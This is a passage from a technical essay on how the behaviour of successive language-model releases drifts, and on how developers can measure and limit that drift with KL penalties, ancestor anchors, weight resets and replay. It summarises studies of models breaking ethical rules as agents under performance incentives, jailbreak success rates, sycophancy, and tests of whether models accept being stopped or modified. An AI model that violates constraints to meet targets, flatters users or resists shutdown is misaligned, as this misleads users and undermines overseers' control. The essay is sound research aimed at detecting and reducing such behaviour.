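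The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which gave them more chances to produce a harmful answer. The models were not always closely related. Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers more model families. It tests models as agents with a performance target that gives them an incentive to break ethical, legal or safety rules. From the older to the newer model, the share of runs with serious misconduct fell in five of nine pairs and rose in four. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than sampling noise.

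Four generations of Google's open Gemma models also show a reversal. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports how often attacks found by an automated search drew harmful answers. The success rate was 21% for the first generation, 19% for the second, 34% for the third and 12% for the fourth. Each figure averages only three runs, so Mitra treats the pattern as suggestive.

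| Test | Versions | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Hostile prompts | Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Hostile prompts | Pixtral 12B to Large | 62% | 55% |
| Hostile prompts | Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 39% | 34% |
| Agent tasks | GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Agent tasks | Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| Agent tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
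| Agent tasks | Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Automated attacks | Gemma 2 to 3 | 19.0% | 33.7% |
| Automated attacks | Gemma 3 to 4 | 33.7% | 12.3% |

If every generation added the same error, harm should keep rising within a model family, but it did not keep rising in Gemma. However, developers test for harmful answers and train against them, so errors are less likely to accumulate steadily here than in behavior that nobody monitors.

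Google publicly describes one model in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as based on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model had a lower misconduct rate, though the drop could be noise, and a clearly lower average severity. GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.1 despite its reportedly new base. If inherited weights were the main cause of deterioration, one would expect the opposite pattern, but two pairs are far too few to settle the question.

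### Families can keep their character without sharing weights

Refusal rates are fairly stable across generations of a model family. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and harmful prompts. On one benchmark, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%, while both almost never complied with harmful ones. Qwen models refused little in every generation tested. With so few generations per family, the difference between families was not statistically significant.

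Meta pretrained Llama 3 from scratch, with a vocabulary four times as large as Llama 2's, so inherited weights cannot explain the resemblance between the two models. Similar training data or guidelines could explain it. An outsider who sees the same trait in two successive releases therefore can't conclude that the second got it from the first.

### Sycophancy, politics and style

Sycophancy does not seem to be rising across the market. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini agreed with users much less than GPT-3.5-era models did, and took neutral positions more often.

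These results depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that they can also depend on whether researchers use a model through its app or its programming interface. A trend across many companies could hide one lineage that is steadily getting worse.

Researchers can learn more when a developer publishes a checkpoint from every stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy throughout the training of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

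If this holds for other models, a developer who restarts every release from the same SFT model would keep most of the sycophancy. A developer who builds a new SFT model from an older model's answers could pass sycophancy on before RLHF begins. The biggest late increase in Yang's data came at an unexpected stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when Olmo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose from 82% after preference training to 94% in the final model.

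Political lean comes closer to a steady trend. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. *Evaluating biases in large language models over time* (2026) compared four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and found the newer ones less left-leaning.

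That could be accumulated drift, but it could equally be deliberate. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes how the company measures bias and works to reduce it, and reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. Repeated correction towards a fixed target would also produce small steps in one direction.

Verbal habits can fade as well. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of language models' influence on academic writing, newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", two words once typical of ChatGPT. Much text containing those words was probably available for training by then, so exposure to a predecessor's habit is evidently not always enough to preserve it.

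### Individual answers change more than averages do

Most audits compare average scores, which can hide large changes in the answers to individual questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, checked individual questions across five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the newer model missed 25% to 29% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 questions Llama 3 had answered correctly, but it correctly answered about 260 that Llama 3 had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

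Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The older models got only 28% to 42% of the questions right, and the losses were concentrated among their low-confidence answers. On GSM8K, the loss ranged from 3% to 24%.

Like Llama 2's trouble with rhymes, these losses show that a model can improve overall while getting worse at particular things, but they do not show that losses accumulate. The study includes two successive Qwen updates (2 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 3) but analyses them separately. Following the same questions through both would show whether answers lost in the first update were regained in the second.

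### Why the cause is so hard to identify

A developer may change the base model, training data, reward and desired behaviour at once between two releases. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the differences they found to any particular part of training, because they had access only to the finished models.

Some apparent regressions are intentional. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes Gemini 2.0 as much safer than 1.5 but too quick to refuse harmless requests. Google therefore trained 2.5 to refuse less, and warns that this can affect automated safety scores. Someone who saw only the scores might mistake this deliberate correction for drift.

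A model can change while keeping the same name. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. On some of the most extreme topics, including physical violence, the last version attempted to persuade people about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers partly credit their own work for the improvement. Audits can therefore change the lineage they measure, because developers fix the problems outsiders report and leave the others alone.

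### A comparison that would isolate lineage

To find out whether lineage itself causes drift, a developer would have to train the same successor in several ways. Suppose an SFT model has already produced a first tuned generation. The developer could then train four versions of the second generation, with identical data, rewards and settings:

| Version | Starting weights | KL reference |
|---|---|---|
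| A | SFT model | SFT model |
| B | SFT model | First generation |
| C | First generation | SFT model |
| D | First generation | First generation |

Comparing A with B, and C with D, would show the effect of the reference. Comparing A with C, and B with D, would show the effect of the starting weights. The penalty would have to be strong enough to matter, unlike the one in Wolf's experiment. Roe and colleagues' restarted and continued DPO cycles correspond roughly to A and D.

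Repeating all four versions with and without the first generation's answers in the fine-tuning data would measure how much later generations inherit through text. Repeating them with the old reward model and with one trained on new comparisons would show how much of the drift depends on a shared error. Each chain would need several generations and several random seeds, and a judge not used in training would have to score every model.

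The experiment also needs a single long run from the SFT model with β divided by the number of generations, to match the chain's weaker overall penalty. Without this run, a developer could mistake the effect of the weaker penalty for an effect of passing through several releases.

This would be very expensive with the largest commercial models, but a small version is feasible with an open model such as Olmo 3. Outsiders rarely know which of the four versions they are looking at with a commercial release.

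## How can accumulated deviation be measured and limited?

A developer who has saved an early model from a lineage can measure how far the newest model has moved from it and penalise that distance in training. The early model, or ancestor, may be the first reference model or any later model whose behaviour the developer has examined and wants to preserve.

### Scoring new answers under an old model

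The developer can estimate the total divergence by sampling answers from the newest model, π_k, and computing the probability of each one under both π_k and the original ancestor, π_0. The average of log π_k(y | x) − log π_0(y | x) over these answers is an unbiased estimate of KL(π_k ‖ π_0). Computing it requires the ancestor's weights and one pass of each model over the text, but no labels.

In the flattery example, a flattering answer from generation 5 has a log-ratio of 2.24 and a plain one has −2.76. Since 94.3% of answers flatter, the average log-ratio is 1.96 nats, and estimating it from 100 answers gives a standard error of about 0.12. The divergence at each step is harder to measure because it is small. At the fifth step it is 0.037 nats, and an estimate from 100 answers would be negative about 6% of the time, even though the true divergence cannot be negative.

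Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, offer a less noisy method. At each position in a sampled answer, they compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the model chose. The estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is never larger than with the chosen token alone.

That method stops working when a new release splits text into different tokens, because the two models no longer assign probabilities to the same set of tokens. The developer can still compare the probabilities of whole texts, as *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) does on one fixed collection. For models that are close together, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance, across texts, of the difference between their log-probabilities. The earlier approximation for small steps is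 a special case of this formula. A developer could store each release's scores on the same texts and compare releases later without keeping all the weights. The approximation gets worse as the models move further apart. For generation 5 of the flattery example, it gives 1.13 nats instead of 1.96.

Divergence from the ancestor is hard to interpret when a generation is built on a new base model. The new model's pretraining gives it different probabilities for almost every sentence, so a large divergence is little evidence of which habits it has inherited or lost, and a better estimator would not solve this.

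Sometimes the natural starting point for measuring drift is not available. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how far reasoning models move away from human language, whose exact distribution nobody can compute. The researchers instead tested how well three other tuned models could follow the trained models' reasoning. Those three had also drifted by unknown amounts, but the researchers thought it very unlikely that all three had drifted to the same place. Successive releases from one lineage would be a poor choice for this test because they may well have drifted together.

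### What the average leaves out

In the earlier example, a model that always cheats where its reference cheated once in 1,000 attempts diverges from that reference by 6.9 nats. If a new release does this on one prompt in 1,000 and matches its ancestor on the rest, the average over all prompts is only 0.007 nats, which any change of style would hide. Developers should therefore measure the divergence separately for each kind of prompt and read the answers where it is largest.

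KL divergence is asymmetric, so its direction also matters. KL(π_k ‖ π_0) averages over the current model's answers, so answers that have disappeared barely affect it. The forward KL, KL(π_0 ‖ π_k), averages over the ancestor's answers, which makes it the better measure of what a lineage has lost.

Neither direction separates wanted change from unwanted change. In the small experiments of *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model almost equally far by another measure of distance (0.01093 and 0.01092), but one model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

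### Does divergence predict forgetting?

The best evidence that KL divergence tracks real damage comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings in all. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks.

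Supervised fine-tuning caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same level of skill on the new task. The forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, largely accounted for the difference. A curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a toy problem, a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and forgot how to recognise clothing. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting there, reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%.

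Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the link between KL and forgetting was causal. In the toy problem, they identified the fully correct labels that would move the network least in KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the distance mattered more than the training method.

The experiments do not show why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills, and they do not include the largest models. They also cover a single round of training and measure only lost skills, whereas a lineage of models can pick up bad habits without losing skills. In the flattery example, the first generation more than doubles its rate of flattery with a shift of 0.073 nats, and its score on a school mathematics benchmark would probably not change.

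*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to measure divergence on old prompts as well. It proves that a small enough divergence on an earlier task's prompts limits the loss of performance on that task. Staying close on the new task's prompts protects the old task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. Shenfeld's method is useful when nobody can list everything a model used to do, but a developer that has released several models usually has prompts from each.

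### Measuring behaviour directly

Developers can test for the particular traits they care about. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four alignment-tuned models, trained them further on mathematics or programming, and measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of correction. The average absolute change in scores was 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

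With supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and measure improved and 30 got worse, so an overall average would have shown almost no change. Some behaviour recovered during training while the model's internal activations kept moving away from their starting point. A model can therefore regain its earlier score without returning to its earlier state.

The small shift under reinforcement learning is encouraging for reasoning models, but programs checked all the answers in that training. A learned reward model that rewards flattery would directly reinforce one of the measured traits.

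Elcock and colleagues counted a change as real only if it passed a statistical test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also measured how often such a test raises a false alarm and how small a change it can detect. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model declines resources or influence it does not need. A second set of the same size tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third uses 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers.

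To find the false alarm rate, Kaplan questioned each of 40 model versions twice and compared the answers. Any difference had to be noise. The test wrongly reported a change in 2 of 40 cases for the first set, 1 of 40 for the second and none for the third, about what its 5% threshold should produce. A developer who ran 15 independent tests at that threshold on an unchanged model would see at least one false alarm 54% of the time.

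Sensitivity depended on the model. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, the first set could detect a change of about 3 points 80% of the time. With reasoning off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest change it could detect that often was about 6.5 to 11 points, and for harmful requests it was 11 to 23. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

Kaplan then deliberately created drift by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. When three quarters were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on scored only 1.2 points below a version trained on correct answers, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. In an earlier trial, the overall score across seven traits also stayed the same even though some of the individual trait scores changed. Developers should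 therefore report traits separately and test with reasoning both on and off.

### The same questions for every generation

These limits on sensitivity are a strong reason to compare each release with a fixed ancestor as well as with its predecessor. Suppose a trait worsens by 1 point per generation, and the smallest change that 30 questions can detect is 3.2 points. A comparison with the predecessor will usually miss the change and would need about 300 questions to detect it. A comparison with the ancestor will probably detect the accumulated change by the fourth generation using only 30.

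The developer should keep the questions out of all training data. It should also run the ancestor again each time instead of reusing its old scores, because the people or models judging the answers can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same. For 17 of 18 models, raters increasingly voted that both answers were bad, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for the other unchanged models reduced that rise to 0.19 points. Judging the ancestor in the same month as the new release corrects for changes in the raters in the same way.

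The ancestor's answers can also change if another company runs it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a Claude model's June and August answers, under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One part of the measured bias had halved, while another had not changed. Kaplan found differences of up to 3 points between servers running the same unmodified open model. The safest course is to keep the weights and run both generations on the same system with the same settings.

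A fixed judge has the same blind spots each time it scores a model. Kaplan argues that these mostly cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but if a lineage's drift falls entirely within a blind spot, the scores will stay flat.

### Adding a second anchor

Once a developer knows that a lineage is drifting, the most direct remedy is to penalise distance from the ancestor as well as from the predecessor. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for a policy with several references. If the ancestor π_0 gets a share α of the penalty and the predecessor gets the rest, generation k maximises

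E[ r(x, y) ] − β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_(k−1)) ]

and the best policy is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x)^α · π_(k−1)(y | x)^(1 − α) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The first two factors are a weighted geometric mean of the references, which replaces the single reference in the usual formula.

To see where a chain of such rounds leads, write every policy as a tilt of the ancestor, π_k ∝ π_0 · exp(s_k), with s_0 = 0. Substituting this into the solution gives

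s_k = (1 − α) · s_(k−1) + r / β

Each generation keeps a fraction 1 − α of the tilt it inherits and adds r/β. If the reward never changes, the terms form a geometric series:

s_k = ( r / (αβ) ) · [ 1 − (1 − α)^k ]

The bracket approaches 1, so the tilt converges to r/(αβ) instead of growing without limit. A single run with only the ancestor as reference and a coefficient of αβ would reach the same tilt, so the penalty towards the predecessor slows convergence but does not change the limit.

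The table applies this to the flattery example, with β at 1.

| Ancestor's share of the penalty (α) | Flattery after five generations | Flattery in the long run | Total divergence in the long run (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% | 100% | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 87.0% | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 76.2% | 94.3% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 43.5% | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 0.07 |

Giving the ancestor a small share of the anchor does little to limit drift. If that share is α, the lineage eventually accumulates 1/α generations' worth of the reward. A share of 0.2 therefore allows as much drift as five generations without the ancestor in the anchor, and a share of 0.5 allows as much as two.

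The second anchor also restores a permanent limit on how much more likely a response can become. For rewards between 0 and R, no response can become more than exp(R/(αβ)) times as likely as it was under the ancestor. With R and β at 1 and α at 0.5, a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the ancestor can never exceed 7.4 in a million. Without the anchor to the ancestor, the limit rises to 2.2% after ten generations.

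Corrections also work faster, because the effect of old rewards fades. If the developer fixes the reward model after the fifth generation so that flattery earns −0.5, then with a share of 0.5 the flattery rate falls from 43.5% to 15.1% after one corrected generation and 7.9% after two. The lineage without an ancestor needed ten corrected generations to get back to 10%. Some of the benefit of re-anchoring also survives, since at the same share, independent errors in the reward models eventually cancel about as well as over three generations of ordinary re-anchoring.

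All of this assumes that each round reaches its optimum, and none of the experiments with repeated RLHF rounds used two anchors. The evidence on single anchors is mixed. Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found that average drift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 3.80 with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1 and 2.29 with a weight of 0.5. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most of their tests. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own samples. The penalty therefore seems to matter more when the model trains on data it didn't generate, or when the reward pushes it in a bad direction.

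A second anchor requires keeping another frozen model in memory and running it on every sample. If the penalty is computed token by token, the ancestor must also share the new model's tokeniser. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so a run on mathematics problems will not keep the model's medical advice close to the ancestor's unless the developer adds medical prompts.

### Anchors that follow slowly

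Another approach keeps a single anchor but gradually moves it by blending a share, η, of the policy's weights into it at each step. This makes the anchor an exponential moving average of the policy. The method resembles the soft update in Trust Region DPO but usually uses a much smaller η.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used such an anchor at Google DeepMind in *BOND*, a method that repeatedly trains the policy to imitate the better of two answers sampled from the anchor. They compared an averaged anchor (η = 0.02) with one that they reset to the current policy every 50 steps. On Gemma 7B, reward rose equally fast with both, but the averaged anchor left the policy significantly closer to the first reference.

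The divergence from the first reference still rose steadily throughout training because repeated selection compounds. If a model already picks the better of two answers, choosing the better of two of its outputs is equivalent to choosing the best of four from the original model. Ten rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024. Each round moves the model about 0.19 nats from its predecessor, but after ten rounds it is about 5.9 nats from the original.

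Zhang and Ba (2026) found in *EMA Policy Gradient* that an averaged anchor also helps on tasks with checkable answers. Replacing GRPO's fixed anchor with an averaged one raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8% when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The method needs no more memory than GRPO with a KL penalty, which already stores a reference. But it can become unstable if the learning rate and β are too high for a model whose outputs are very sensitive to small changes in its weights.

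Neither result shows that an averaged anchor limits drift across releases. Suppose a developer used one for the flattery lineage, with η at 0.2 per generation, and that averaging weights also averages log-probabilities, which is only roughly true. Flattery would reach 94.3% after 21 generations instead of five. The slower drift would give the developer more time to notice the problem, but flattery would keep rising because the anchor keeps moving toward the policy.

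### Moving the weights back

A developer can also let training move the model freely and then pull the weights back towards an earlier point. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps a moving average of the policy during training. At set intervals, it replaces the policy with that average and then resets the average to the initial model. A hard reset of the reference, as in ProRL, instead leaves the policy unchanged and updates the reference to match it.

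The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that learned to answer technical questions, with a small KL penalty in both versions.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Programming problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| PPO with Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

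Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Elastic Reset kept the programming ability that ordinary PPO lost, with almost no extra computation. In smaller experiments, resetting the averaged weights to the initial model improved the balance between reward and drift. The method is sensitive to when the resets happen, and the researchers timed them by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting. They had no gold reward model, so part of the reward gain could be overoptimisation.

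A simpler version averages the weights once, after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, blended a 3-billion-parameter model's weights from before and after RLHF. For a given reward, the blend kept more of the original abilities than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights. Blending still lowered the reward, and the developer has to choose by how much.

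The effect of blending on a lineage depends on which older model is used. If every generation ends with an equal blend of its new weights and the first model's, and averaged weights are again treated as averaged log-probabilities, the tilt halves each time and flattery settles at about 23%. Wolf and colleagues tested a blend that had no fixed ancestor to return to, which helps explain why its divergence from the SFT model still compounded. Restarting every round from the SFT model is the extreme case of returning to an ancestor.

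### Replaying older data

Replay means mixing data from earlier training into the new round. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses it for a model with one old behaviour and one new one. Supervised fine-tuning on the new behaviour alone eventually removes the old one. If a tenth of the data shows the old behaviour, the best-fitting model produces it a tenth of the time. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the target already includes the old behaviour. Replay leaves that target unchanged but helps when a small batch contains no examples of the old behaviour.

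Replay did poorly when Lin and colleagues used it to preserve abilities learned in pretraining. Even with four times as much old data as RLHF data, it performed worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. However, their sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. A developer who wants to preserve the behaviour of earlier releases has much less to cover, and Llama 2 appeared to regain its ability to rhyme when Meta reused the best answers from older versions.

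Replaying old answers also passes on the old habits in them, and filtering, as OpenAI did with creature words, removes only the habits someone has noticed. Replaying old prompts and sampling new answers avoids some of this problem. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but that sampling new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. Sampling new answers cannot bring back a response the current model no longer gives, so a developer may need to replay old answers as well.

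### The cost of keeping an ancestor

An ancestor penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose the reward model had been right from the start and gave flattery a reward of −0.5. Five generations of ordinary re-anchoring would cut flattery from 10% to 0.9%, and further rounds would bring it close to zero. If half the penalty were anchored to the ancestor instead, flattery would never fall below 3.9%. Elcock and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when stronger penalties also reversed some of the improvements from fine-tuning.

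The choice of ancestor matters as much as the strength of the penalty for deviating from it. An SFT model is the usual candidate, but in the three open models that Yang and colleagues examined, the SFT version already showed most of the sycophancy of the later versions. Keeping later generations close to such a model would help preserve that sycophancy.

A developer can reduce this drawback by applying the ancestor penalty only where the ancestor is worth copying. For example, the developer could apply a strong penalty on prompts about medical advice or shutdown, and none on programming tasks with reliable tests. Both kinds of training change the same weights, so the developer would still have to check that improving the model's programming did not alter the protected behaviour.

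Any ancestor will eventually be out of date. If the developer replaces it every ten releases, drift is limited within each span but can continue from one span to the next, so a new ancestor deserves a more thorough audit than an ordinary release. Switching to a new base model forces the developer to replace the ancestor, because the new weights cannot usefully be averaged with the old ones and the KL divergence between the two models is hard to interpret. The developer can still replay old prompts and give both models the same test questions.
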